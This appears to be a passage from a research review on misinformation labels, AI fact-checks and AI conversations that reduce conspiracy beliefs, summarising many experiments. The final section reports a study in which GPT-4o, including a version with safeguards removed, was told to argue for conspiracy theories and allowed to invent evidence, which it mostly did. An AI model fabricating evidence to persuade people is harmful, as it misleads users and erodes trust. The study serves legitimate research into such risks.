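While the implied truth effect makes people more confident in unlabelled posts, some corrections make them doubt true information. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran the same experiment with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Participants saw social media posts containing a fact-check, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. A control group saw none of these posts.

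In the United States, a fact-check that emphasised who had made the false claim lowered ratings of false claims by 0.352 points and of true claims by 0.106. A version that emphasised the claim itself lowered ratings of false claims by 0.374 points and had no statistically significant effect on ratings of true ones. This is weak evidence that the second version is better, because the old and new versions of each intervention rarely differed significantly across the study. Both fact-checks reduced belief in false claims more than in true ones and so improved discernment, which none of the media-literacy tips or news coverage did.

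As with wrong flags, the net effect changes when most posts are true. If the first fact-check shifted ratings by the same amounts for every post in a feed, it would make them more accurate overall only if more than about 23% of the posts were false. Amarasinghe and colleagues found a lower share of false posts on every platform mentioned earlier, including TikTok, where it was 20.1%. The calculation also assumes that doubting a true post is as harmful as believing a false one.

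The second assumption is doubtful. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, both the extra doubt and the reduction in false beliefs had disappeared. In Hong Kong, neither effect was statistically significant even at first. Most of the interventions also didn't change people's trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions. A single exposure therefore seems to make people suspicious only briefly, although people who see corrections every day might stay suspicious.

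Both teams' results can be right. Pennycook and colleagues showed labelled and unlabelled headlines side by side, so participants could treat a missing label as information about a particular headline. Hoes and colleagues showed a fact-check first and then asked about claims without any labels, which left participants with only a general reminder that falsehoods are common. The second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Once missing labels no longer implied that a headline was true, people were less willing to share unlabelled true headlines than if they had seen no labels (35.2% against 40.9%).

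### Labels on authentic content

Most label experiments put warnings only on false posts. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) instead attached misinformation and deepfake labels to an authentic political speech. They were interested in politicians who dismiss real evidence as fake, but readers usually can't tell whether a wrong label comes from malice or from a machine's error.

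The labels made the genuine speech less credible. The effects lasted for three days, and they occurred even when the label appeared some time after the video. The labels were less likely to change people's views on policy than their view of the video. Hameleers and Marquart also report that participants found the more extreme accusations of disinformation less credible than milder labels of misinformation. This suggests that a mildly worded wrong flag from an AI fact-checker could do more damage than an extreme one, since people are more likely to believe it.

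Politicians can benefit from false claims that a real video is a deepfake. In an online experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), participants saw video evidence of a possible political scandal, followed by either an apology from the politician or that claim. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability higher, partly because more of them thought the video was fake. If an AI system also wrongly flagged the video as fake, many viewers might regard this as independent confirmation of the politician's story.

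A correct label can also mislead people who misunderstand it. Several governments now require platforms or developers to label AI-generated images, partly to protect people from misinformation. These labels show how an image was made, not whether the accompanying claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested them in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, where 1,354 people judged true and false news posts with either AI-generated or human-made images.

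The labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images, as lawmakers hope they will. But participants also became more hesitant about true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. They seem to have taken the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that it was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues interpret this as overreliance on the labels. It resembles the implied truth effect, except that these labels weren't verdicts on the claims. Even a labelling system that worked as intended would therefore make people more likely to believe a false caption under a real photograph, which is a common kind of misinformation.

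### AI, experts and other users as sources

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) tested whether people respond differently to the same warning depending on who issues it. The 2,049 participants, all American users of Facebook and Twitter, each saw eight posts, four of them false, and rated how much they trusted each one and how likely they were to share it. Four groups saw warnings on the false posts, with a different source named for each group: an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform. A fifth group saw no warnings.

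All four warnings reduced trust in false posts. The table shows each reduction on a scale from −1 (complete distrust) to 1 (complete trust). It also shows the effect among participants who distrusted news organisations, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 is a shift of half the typical spread in people's scores.

| Source of the warning | Reduction in trust, all participants | Effect among people who distrust news organisations |
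|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.144 | 0.471 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.121 | 0.213 |
| Other users | 0.111 | 0.198 |
| The platform | 0.100 | not significant |

Among all participants, AI warnings worked slightly better than warnings from other sources, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant once Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. The difference between AI and fact-checkers was never significant. AI warnings had a larger advantage among people who distrusted news organisations, for whom they worked better than any of the others. For people who trusted the news, the source of the warning made no difference. One possible reason is that many people think of machines as neutral, so those who regard journalists as biased may see AI as an alternative.

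The effects on sharing were smaller, and warnings from other users had no reliable effect. Participants were already very unwilling to share the false posts, so labels could not reduce sharing much. The sample was younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, and Horne collected the data in May 2023, when far fewer people had experience with chatbots. People who have since seen AI systems make mistakes may respond differently.

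Jia, Boltz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy*, found that the effect of labels also depended on readers' politics. They showed 1,677 people false posts about COVID-19 with a liberal or conservative slant. Labels from an algorithm, other users and fact-checkers all reduced liberals' belief in both kinds of post and conservatives' belief in liberal posts. For posts with a conservative slant, conservatives responded to labels from the algorithm and fact-checkers but not to those from other users. Horne found tentative evidence of a similar pattern. Conservatives reacted more strongly to warnings from AI than to those from the platform, but tests of whether political leaning changed the effect of each warning were not significant.

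Horne found almost no difference between AI and fact-checkers in their effect on sharing, but a 2020 experiment by Waheeb Yaqub and colleagues, which measured only sharing, did find one. According to Jia and colleagues, fact-checkers' labels in that experiment discouraged people from sharing false headlines more than labels from an algorithm or from other users did. *More Than Just Warnings* (Tang, Rohles and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 537 people in which some of an AI system's assessments drew on a post's content, such as its factual accuracy or writing style, and others on its context, such as the reputation of the source. This made little difference to people's opinions. Giving a probability instead of a plain "true" or "false" mattered more and led to more nuanced opinions. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* reports that labelling AI-generated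 images had limited impact overall and that its effectiveness varied with the context.

The named source of a warning label usually seems to matter less than whether there is a label at all. In Horne's data, even the least effective source reduced trust by 0.100, and the gap between it and the most effective source was 0.044. The main exception involves people who distrust institutions. A platform that wants to reach people who distrust the press may gain something by naming an AI as the source. That doesn't settle whether it should, because the advantage depends on people's trust in AI and not on whether the AI is more accurate.

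### Stated trust and actual reliance

Asking people which labels they consider effective produces a different ranking. In *Journalistic interventions matter*, Jia and Lee (2024) surveyed 1,003 Americans in March 2022, who rated labels from several sources from 1 to 7 on effectiveness and on their own confidence in them. Fact-checkers scored highest at 4.24, followed by news media (4.12), algorithms (4.02) and other users (3.88). Fact-checkers' lead over algorithms was statistically significant but small, and Republicans rated every source lower than Democrats did.

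The survey and Horne's experiment differ most clearly on the role of trust in the news. In the survey, people who trusted the news media more also rated algorithms' labels higher, and this link was as strong as for fact-checkers' labels. In the experiment, trust in news organisations affected how people responded to labels from fact-checkers, other users and the platform, but had no detectable effect on how they responded to AI labels. Someone who distrusts the press may therefore give all labels low ratings but still follow the AI's. However, the two studies used different samples, and people who rate a label's effectiveness may be guessing how it affects others.

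An experiment led by researchers at Penn State found no overall difference in trust between AI and human fact-checkers (McVerry, 2026, *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*). In the study, 291 Americans saw six headlines in simulated posts, some with a verdict from an AI and some with one from human fact-checkers. Participants thought of AI as objective and accurate but lacking in human judgement, and these opposing views cancelled out. They trusted AI more to spot suspicious wording and humans more to compare evidence from several sources. They also preferred verdicts with some explanation to verdicts without any.

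These beliefs are a poor guide to when an AI fact-checker is likely to be wrong. Current systems can search the web and compare sources, and S. Shyam Sundar, a co-author of the study, argues that AI can be much better than people at sifting through evidence. These systems often make mistakes for other reasons, such as not searching at all or relying on search snippets without opening the pages. A person who trusted an AI's view of a post's wording but ignored its evidence could easily follow it in the wrong cases.

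Stated trust helps predict how strongly people respond to warning labels, but it is a bad predictor of whether a label will work at all. In Martel and Rand's experiments, people who said they distrusted fact-checkers responded less to fact-checkers' labels, and in Horne's experiment the platform's warnings had no significant effect on people who distrusted social media platforms. But in a 2019 study by Haeseung Seo and colleagues, mentioned by Jia and colleagues, an algorithm's warnings raised the share of correct decisions about false news from 70.1% to 78.3%, even though participants had little trust in the warnings. A platform that dropped labels because users said they distrusted them would probably lose a real benefit.

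These experiments don't show how people arrive at their answers. A participant who sees a "false" label and rates the headline as false may have reconsidered the headline or copied the label. In the experiments by Martel and Rand, Pennycook and colleagues, and Horne, every label was correct, so copying the label always gave the right answer. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers knew which posts were false and answered accordingly, without changing their minds.

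Some evidence suggests that people don't simply copy the AI's verdicts. In Horne's experiment, the posts that people trusted most without labels were still trusted more than other posts when they all carried warnings, so the content still mattered. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study said the AI's assessments encouraged critical thinking, although people may not be good judges of that. However, while about 90% of Horne's participants who saw labels remembered seeing some, on average they correctly recalled only 60% of the labelled headlines. If people forget which claims were labelled, the effect of the correction may fade while the claim remains familiar.

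To tell whether people evaluate warning labels or simply accept them, researchers would need to put "false" labels on some true posts as well, and measure what people believe about each post without a label. People who weigh a label against their own knowledge should resist wrong labels more than correct ones, at least on subjects they know something about. If wrong labels change beliefs as much as correct ones do, people are relying on the label alone, and the benefit of labelling depends entirely on how often the labels are right.

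## Experiments with written AI fact checks

A written fact check gives reasons as well as a verdict. The reasons might help readers notice a wrong verdict, or might make it more convincing. Researchers can study this by using fact checks written by an AI system, including any mistakes it made. This avoids a weakness of most label experiments, which use only correct labels.

### The ChatGPT 3.5 experiment

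In the best-known test, DeVerna and colleagues collected ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts on their 40 political headlines in January 2023. The model labeled most of the false headlines as false, but it confirmed few of the true ones and gave uncertain verdicts on most of the rest.

The researchers then showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans, recruited to match the population on gender, age, race, education and party. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Each half had four groups. The control group saw only the headlines, a second group also saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, a third could click to reveal it, and a fourth saw fact checks written by people.

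The table shows how far each group's discernment differed from the control group's, in percentage points. For sharing, discernment is the percentage of true headlines people would share minus the percentage of false headlines they would share.

| Fact checks | Discernment in belief | 95% interval | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, always shown | −4.5 | −10.0 to 0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, on request | −0.3 | −5.5 to 5.0 | −0.7 |
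| Written by people | +18.1 | 12.0 to 24.0 | +9.0 |

None of the ChatGPT effects is statistically significant. This isn't just a matter of a small sample, because the first interval rules out a gain of more than about one point. The human checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which went up by 15.6 points. (Press coverage sometimes confuses the two figures. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, gives 18 points as the rise in belief in true headlines.)

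These results don't show that people do better with human fact-checkers than with AI in general, because the human checks were always right, whereas ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines. The human checks also had a clearer format. Each began with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True", then said whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers collected the human-check data between March and June 2024, at the request of reviewers, but compared them with a control group from March 2023. Some participants in the later group may have already learned which headlines were true.

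### How each verdict changed belief

ChatGPT's checks changed some beliefs, mostly for the worse. Belief fell by 12.75 points for the four true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly flagged as false, and rose by 9.12 points for the two false headlines that it was unsure about.

The next table uses the researchers' regression, which adjusts for age and education and so gives slightly different figures. The last column multiplies each change by the share of true or false headlines it applies to, which gives each kind of verdict's contribution to the overall change in discernment.

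| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Contribution to discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | 3 | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| True | "Unsure" | 13 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| True | "False" | 4 | −12.0 | −2.4 |
| False | "False" | 18 | +2.9 | −2.6 |
| False | "Unsure" | 2 | +9.8 | −1.0 |

The contributions add up to −4.5 points. Most surprisingly, belief in the 18 headlines that ChatGPT correctly called false rose slightly. The rise is significant in the regression but not in a simpler comparison of averages, so DeVerna and colleagues left it out of their main results. The cautious reading is that the correct "false" verdicts had no effect, which still means that participants followed "false" verdicts only when they were wrong.

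This may be partly because fewer participants believed the 18 correctly flagged headlines to begin with. Without fact checks, participants were 36 points more likely to believe the four wrongly flagged ones. People who did believe one of the 18 may also have been hard to persuade, since the human fact checks lowered belief in false headlines by only about 2.4 points.

The result for "unsure" verdicts on false headlines comes from only two headlines, so something peculiar to them could explain it. ChatGPT often wrote that a claim was possible but that it had no information about it, and readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. Participants couldn't have known that this would be a sensible guess in this set, where most "unsure" verdicts were on true headlines, and their belief in the 13 true headlines rated "unsure" hardly changed.

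### What full deference would have achieved

Would participants have done better by simply accepting everything ChatGPT told them? That depends on what they did with "unsure". Let b be the share of "unsure" headlines that a completely deferential reader believes. This reader believes every headline with a "true" verdict and none with a "false" verdict, which gives

- true headlines believed: (3 + 13b) / 20 = 0.15 + 0.65b
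- false headlines believed: 2b / 20 = 0.10b
- discernment: 0.15 + 0.55b.

The control group, which had no help, had a discernment of 0.393, or about 39 points. The group that always saw ChatGPT's answers scored about 35. A reader who treated "unsure" as "false" would score 15 points. One who believed 44% of the "unsure" headlines would match the control group, and one who believed all of them would reach 70.

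A more realistic reader would follow ChatGPT's definite verdicts and use her own judgement when it was unsure. Among the headlines it was unsure about, the control group's belief was about 37 points higher for the 13 true ones than for the two false ones. If she believed 67% of those true headlines and 30% of the false ones, for example, her discernment would be about 55 points, close to the 57 points of the group with human checks. ChatGPT 3.5 was poor at confirming true headlines, but its answers contained enough information to help people considerably.

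Hardly anyone follows a fact-checker completely. Someone who accepted every human check would have scored 100 points, while people who saw those checks rose from 39 to 57, about 30% of the possible gain. By a rough calculation, if readers of ChatGPT's checks had achieved 30% of the gain available to the realistic reader, their discernment would have risen by about 5 points, well above the interval's upper limit of 0.9. Low reliance therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Participants also chose poorly which of ChatGPT's checks to rely on.

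### People who chose to see the answer

When participants in the group that could click for ChatGPT's answer opened it, they were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false than when they left it closed. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines of every kind.

These differences don't show that reading the answers caused people to believe or share more. The researchers randomly assigned who had the button, but participants chose when to press it. Someone who already believes a headline may click to confirm it, then keep believing it when ChatGPT disagrees. The differences also reflect who opened the answers. About half the participants opened an average of 36.7 of the 40 answers, while the others averaged 7.5. The frequent clickers may already have been more inclined to believe and share headlines.

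The randomised comparison supports this. Participants opened the answers for just over half of the headlines. If opening them had raised belief in false headlines by 29 points, the whole group's belief in those headlines would have been about 15 points higher than the control group's. In the regression, the difference was only half a point. Comparing X users who ask Grok for fact checks with users who don't has the same problem, because people choose whether to ask.

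### Newer models

Two later studies come fairly close to repeating DeVerna and colleagues' design with a newer model, and both found that AI fact checks worked. No published experiment seems to have done so exactly.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, alongside an analysis of how people use Grok and Perplexity on X. Reading fact checks from an LLM made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. That comparison is indirect, because studies differ in their claims, participants and questions. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact checks when they knew Grok had written them, but there was no such split for Perplexity.

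*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports in more detail what happened after right and wrong verdicts. Its two experiments, with 705 Americans in total, used GPT-5.1 connected to a search tool. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot about them and rated them again. The chatbot had to begin with a verdict of "true", "false" or "unverifiable", then explain it in fewer than 300 words with links to sources. Participants could ask further questions, but the first reply was already a complete written fact check.

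The researchers gave one chatbot left-leaning news outlets as sources and the other right-leaning ones, and instructed each to reflect the corresponding ideology. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second people chose one. Both were much more accurate on true headlines than ChatGPT 3.5 had been. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones. The right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones.

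The table shows the average change in trust after each verdict.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones. Because most verdicts were correct, the chatbots improved people's judgements overall. Even if accuracy was at its lowest reported figures, 80% for true headlines and 85% for false ones, and every other answer was wrong, trust in true headlines would still have risen relative to trust in false ones by at least 1.1 points on the five-point scale.

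A wrong "false" verdict reduced trust in a true headline by about as much as a correct "true" verdict raised it. A better model made wrong "false" verdicts rarer but didn't make readers better at resisting them. People did seem somewhat more resistant to wrong "true" verdicts, which raised trust by less than half as much as correct ones. But the chatbots may have made their mistakes on unusual headlines, so the headlines they got wrong aren't strictly comparable to the ones they got right.

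### Why the results differ

If the newer model was right more often, that could explain only part of the difference in results. Wrong flags account for 2.4 points of lost discernment in the earlier experiment, but accuracy cannot explain why the same verdict had different effects. ChatGPT's correct "false" verdicts did not reduce belief, whereas GPT-5.1's reduced trust by about 0.8 points on the five-point scale. DeVerna told Dolan that the version of ChatGPT in his experiment was "now outdated" and that other models or more interactive settings might give different results.

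ChatGPT's many "unsure" verdicts explain more of the gap between its checks and the human ones than the four true headlines it wrongly flagged do. If ChatGPT had confirmed the 13 true headlines it was unsure about, and readers had responded as strongly as they did to human checks, discernment would have been about 9.4 points higher, a gain of 4.9 points instead of a loss of 4.5. Confirming the four wrongly flagged headlines would have added another 5.5 points. Together, these changes would have closed about two thirds of the gap. The rest comes from weaker responses to ChatGPT's correct "true" verdicts and higher belief in false headlines among people who saw its answers.

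The wording of an uncertain verdict may matter too. In He and colleagues' experiments, "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, while ChatGPT's "unsure" answers raised belief in them. Readers may reasonably treat a web search that found no support for a claim differently from a statement that the system has no information. This is speculative, since the experiments differed in many other ways and ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines.

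The headlines also favoured the newer systems. DeVerna and colleagues' true headlines tended to be more recent than their false ones, which may have made them harder for a model without web search to confirm. He and colleagues chose headlines from the previous six months, and their chatbots could look them up. All the false headlines came from fact-checking websites, and the chatbots were told to include such sites among their sources where possible, so they could often find a verdict that a professional had already published.

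That advantage would disappear for a fresh rumour. A test of 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims suggests that chatbots may struggle without such help even on claims that professionals have checked. The task there was harder, because the models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings. But giving models selected evidence can improve their performance, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The result from He and colleagues is probably a better guide to what a carefully configured fact-checker can do than to what people get from an ordinary chatbot.

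The experiments also measured belief differently. DeVerna and colleagues recorded a yes or no for each headline. Someone who went from thinking a headline was 40% likely to be true to thinking it was 10% likely would probably answer "no" both times, so this measure would miss the change. The five-point scale used by He and colleagues could detect it. But their participants rated the same headline before and after using the chatbot, and there was no comparison group that rated it twice without help. Some participants may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it.

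Participants in the study by He and colleagues also had to ask the chatbot something before they could rate a headline again, which probably made them pay more attention to its reply. DeVerna and colleagues could display ChatGPT's answers but couldn't make participants read them, and each participant had 40 headlines to get through. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because DeVerna and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a check of whether they had followed instructions, which was more than half of the people in most groups.

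Better accuracy, fewer "unsure" verdicts and clearer answers probably all contributed. Researchers could separate these effects by showing people old and new models' answers to the same headlines and asking the same question about belief. They could also rewrite ChatGPT 3.5's answers in the format of the human checks without changing the verdicts. If the correct "false" verdicts then reduced belief, the problem would have been how the original answers were written.

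### Knowing that an AI wrote the check

People might also trust a fact check less simply because an AI wrote it. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) tested this in three online experiments with 3,978 participants. The experiments presented fact checks as the work of people, as written entirely by AI, or as written by a person and automatically retrieved by AI.

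The checks improved discernment even when people knew AI was involved, including among participants who did not start out with a positive attitude towards it. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact check when they knew AI was involved. Neither kind of check significantly changed how people felt about the politicians concerned or how competent they considered them. These experiments test the effect of naming AI as the source, so they can't show whether an AI's own mistakes would have changed people's reactions.

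Other studies also found that a general "AI" label makes little difference. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found this for persuasive messages more broadly. The label doesn't seem to make messages more persuasive either. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026) found that fact checks attributed to AI worked no better than those attributed to humans, even among people who strongly believe that machines are objective. Explaining how the fact-checking worked had more effect, narrowing the gap between political groups in how credible they found the fact-checker. Among people who distrust the news, Horne's warning labels seemed to work better when attributed to AI, but that advantage may not carry over to written fact checks.

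A named product, unlike AI in general, can have a political reputation. The split over Grok appeared only when participants knew which model had written the check, so the content alone can't explain it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) supports the idea that reputation matters. In its experiment with 2,144 Americans, briefly warning participants that ChatGPT was politically biased against them made its corrections of economic misconceptions less persuasive.

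It is therefore surprising that the slant of He and colleagues' chatbots mattered so little. Most people noticed it, but the chatbots reduced trust in false headlines by about the same amount whichever side they seemed to be on. The main exception was true headlines that were politically distant from the participant's own views. Correct verdicts raised trust in these headlines less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. Perhaps people object less to a chatbot that cites Fox News or MSNBC than to a brand they associate with a political camp. The chatbots also had no public history of controversy for participants to remember.

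Political slant did affect which chatbot people chose. Given a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. An AI fact-checker seen as partisan may therefore lose more influence because people on the other side never use it than because they read its answers and reject them.

### Detail, confidence and misread answers

How an AI words a correct answer also affects whether people accept it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place or whether a policy was fair. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, read an AI's response and then adjusted their rating. The AI was always right about the factual claims, though nobody told participants this.

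Accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The AI was always right, so accuracy would have reached 100% if everyone had followed it. Participants made less than half of that possible improvement. The true share may be slightly lower, because the researchers excluded ten people who scored below 50% on these claims and who had probably ignored or misunderstood the AI.

The researchers varied the detail and tone of the responses. Brief responses contained one fact and one source, while detailed ones contained several facts, sources and statistics. The tone was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or assertive ("undoubtedly"). Detailed responses were more persuasive than brief ones. On average, neutral responses moved people 15.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for assertive ones and 10.6 for hesitant ones. These averages include opinions as well as facts.

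The hesitant tone therefore made people less willing to accept correct information, which may help explain the weak response to some of ChatGPT 3.5's answers. A hesitant tone can still be useful if an AI fact-checker uses it mainly when it is likely to be wrong, but in this experiment tone was unrelated to accuracy.

People who felt strongly about a claim beforehand also changed their beliefs less. This may be a bigger obstacle in politics than for questions about the Olympics. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,372 participants, on automated corrections of a false claim about gun control. It describes prior beliefs as a limit on how well such corrections work.

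In 19.3% of Wu and colleagues' trials, people moved away from the AI's position. Misreading that position accounts for a little over a third of this apparent backfire. When asked what the AI's position was, participants got it wrong in 9.8% of trials. They moved away from its actual position in 75% of those trials, compared with 13% of the others. Many of those who misread the AI were presumably trying to follow it. People moved away from the position they thought the AI had taken in only 12.2% of trials.

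Some of that confusion may come from the format. For factual claims, the AI answered a related question and left participants to work out whether the claim was true. For example, if a claim named the wrong Olympic city, the AI would name the right one without saying that the claim was false. A fact check that starts with a clear verdict should be harder to misread, but readers would also be more easily misled when the verdict is wrong.

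The remaining 12.2% isn't a reliable measure of backfire either. It includes opinions, on which people can reasonably find an AI's argument weak and become surer of their own view. It also counts every shift in the wrong direction, even one point on the 100-point scale. Wu and colleagues had no group that gave a second rating without seeing an AI response, so they could not tell how many of these shifts were ordinary variation in answers.

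## Experiments with conversations that correct beliefs

Unlike a written fact check, an AI in conversation can respond to each person's own reasons for a belief. It can also make dozens of claims in a few minutes, more than most people could check. Both abilities might help an AI spread false beliefs as well as correct them, and researchers have tested both uses.

### The 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories

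*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that most believers had never heard answers to their own arguments. A general history of the Apollo programme, for example, does little to answer someone who doubts the moon landing because the flag seems to wave. Many researchers thought instead that people hold conspiracy beliefs to meet psychological needs, which would make facts useless against them.

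MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) describes the procedure. Participants wrote down a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A randomly chosen control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rated their confidence in the theory again. In the first of the study's two experiments, the researchers also asked participants to rate it ten days and two months later.

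The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, so a confidence of 80 would drop to about 64. About one in four participants stopped believing the theory, meaning their confidence fell below the midpoint of the scale. The effect had not faded after two months, but the evidence for this comes only from the first experiment, which had 748 participants. The follow-ups measured belief in the theory people had discussed. They did not test whether people had become better at judging new claims unaided, but a separate month-long study did.

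The AI changed fewer minds among people who considered the theory central to their worldview, but it still had some effect on them. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reported that it also worked on people who strongly distrusted AI. This is another case of people relying on a source they say they distrust. Participants also became less confident in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed.

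A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an accurate AI argues with people whose beliefs are mostly false, but not whether participants would have noticed if the AI had been wrong.

In 2026 Science published an expression of concern about the paper. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and size. In the data they released in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 people, down from the 2,190 first reported, and the reduction is still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote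 the 2010 paper on backfire, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

### Which part of the conversation persuades people

The same three researchers then looked for the cause of the effect. In *Just the facts*, GPT-4 held eight versions of the conversation, each with a different feature changed, with a total of 1,297 participants. The effect survived most of the changes, and the researchers attribute it to the facts and evidence the AI supplies.

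People might also listen to an AI because it seems impartial, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. GPT-4o argued with all of them, but the researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Neither the label nor a more human-like style made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, or about 12%. Other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by 5 points. These effects are smaller than in the 2024 experiment, perhaps partly because the conversations had two rounds instead of three.

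A separate team got a different result about the label. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with participants. Participants' confidence in the theories fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points when they thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a communication student. In a control group, confidence rose by just under 1 point. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral.

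Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions and have become warier in general since the earlier study. Part of the gap may also arise because they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and who may have been the hardest to persuade. By a rough calculation, if these people were included and none had changed their minds, the human label's advantage would shrink from about 6 points to under 2. Boissin and colleagues kept such people in their main analysis, and leaving them out didn't change the result.

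The source of a correction can still matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias made ChatGPT's corrections less persuasive, and that the stronger version of the warning also made people less willing to have such a conversation again.

Other experiments extended the method to beliefs that seem harder to change. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI that tailored its reply to the person's information and one that tailored it to the person's values worked equally well, and both did better than telling people that the claim was wrong. Both versions fact-checked the claim, so the result doesn't show that values can replace facts. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that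 conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet weakened such beliefs among 1,224 participants.

Conversations can also reduce conspiracy beliefs soon after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans, recruited in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with an AI reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with a control group that either read a fact sheet or discussed something else with the AI.

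### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

In all of these studies, the AI argued against false or doubtful beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also had it argue for them, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

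Choosing people who were unsure made the comparison fair, since committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways, but the results may not apply to either group. There was no control group without a persuasive conversation, because earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. The third experiment repeated the second but told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, participants talked to one of four leading models of the time, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table leaves out one of these models, GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently.

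| Experiment and model | Obeyed when told to argue for the theory | Change in belief, AI told to argue for | Change in belief, AI told to argue against | False claims when told to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: GPT-4o told to be truthful | 85% | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
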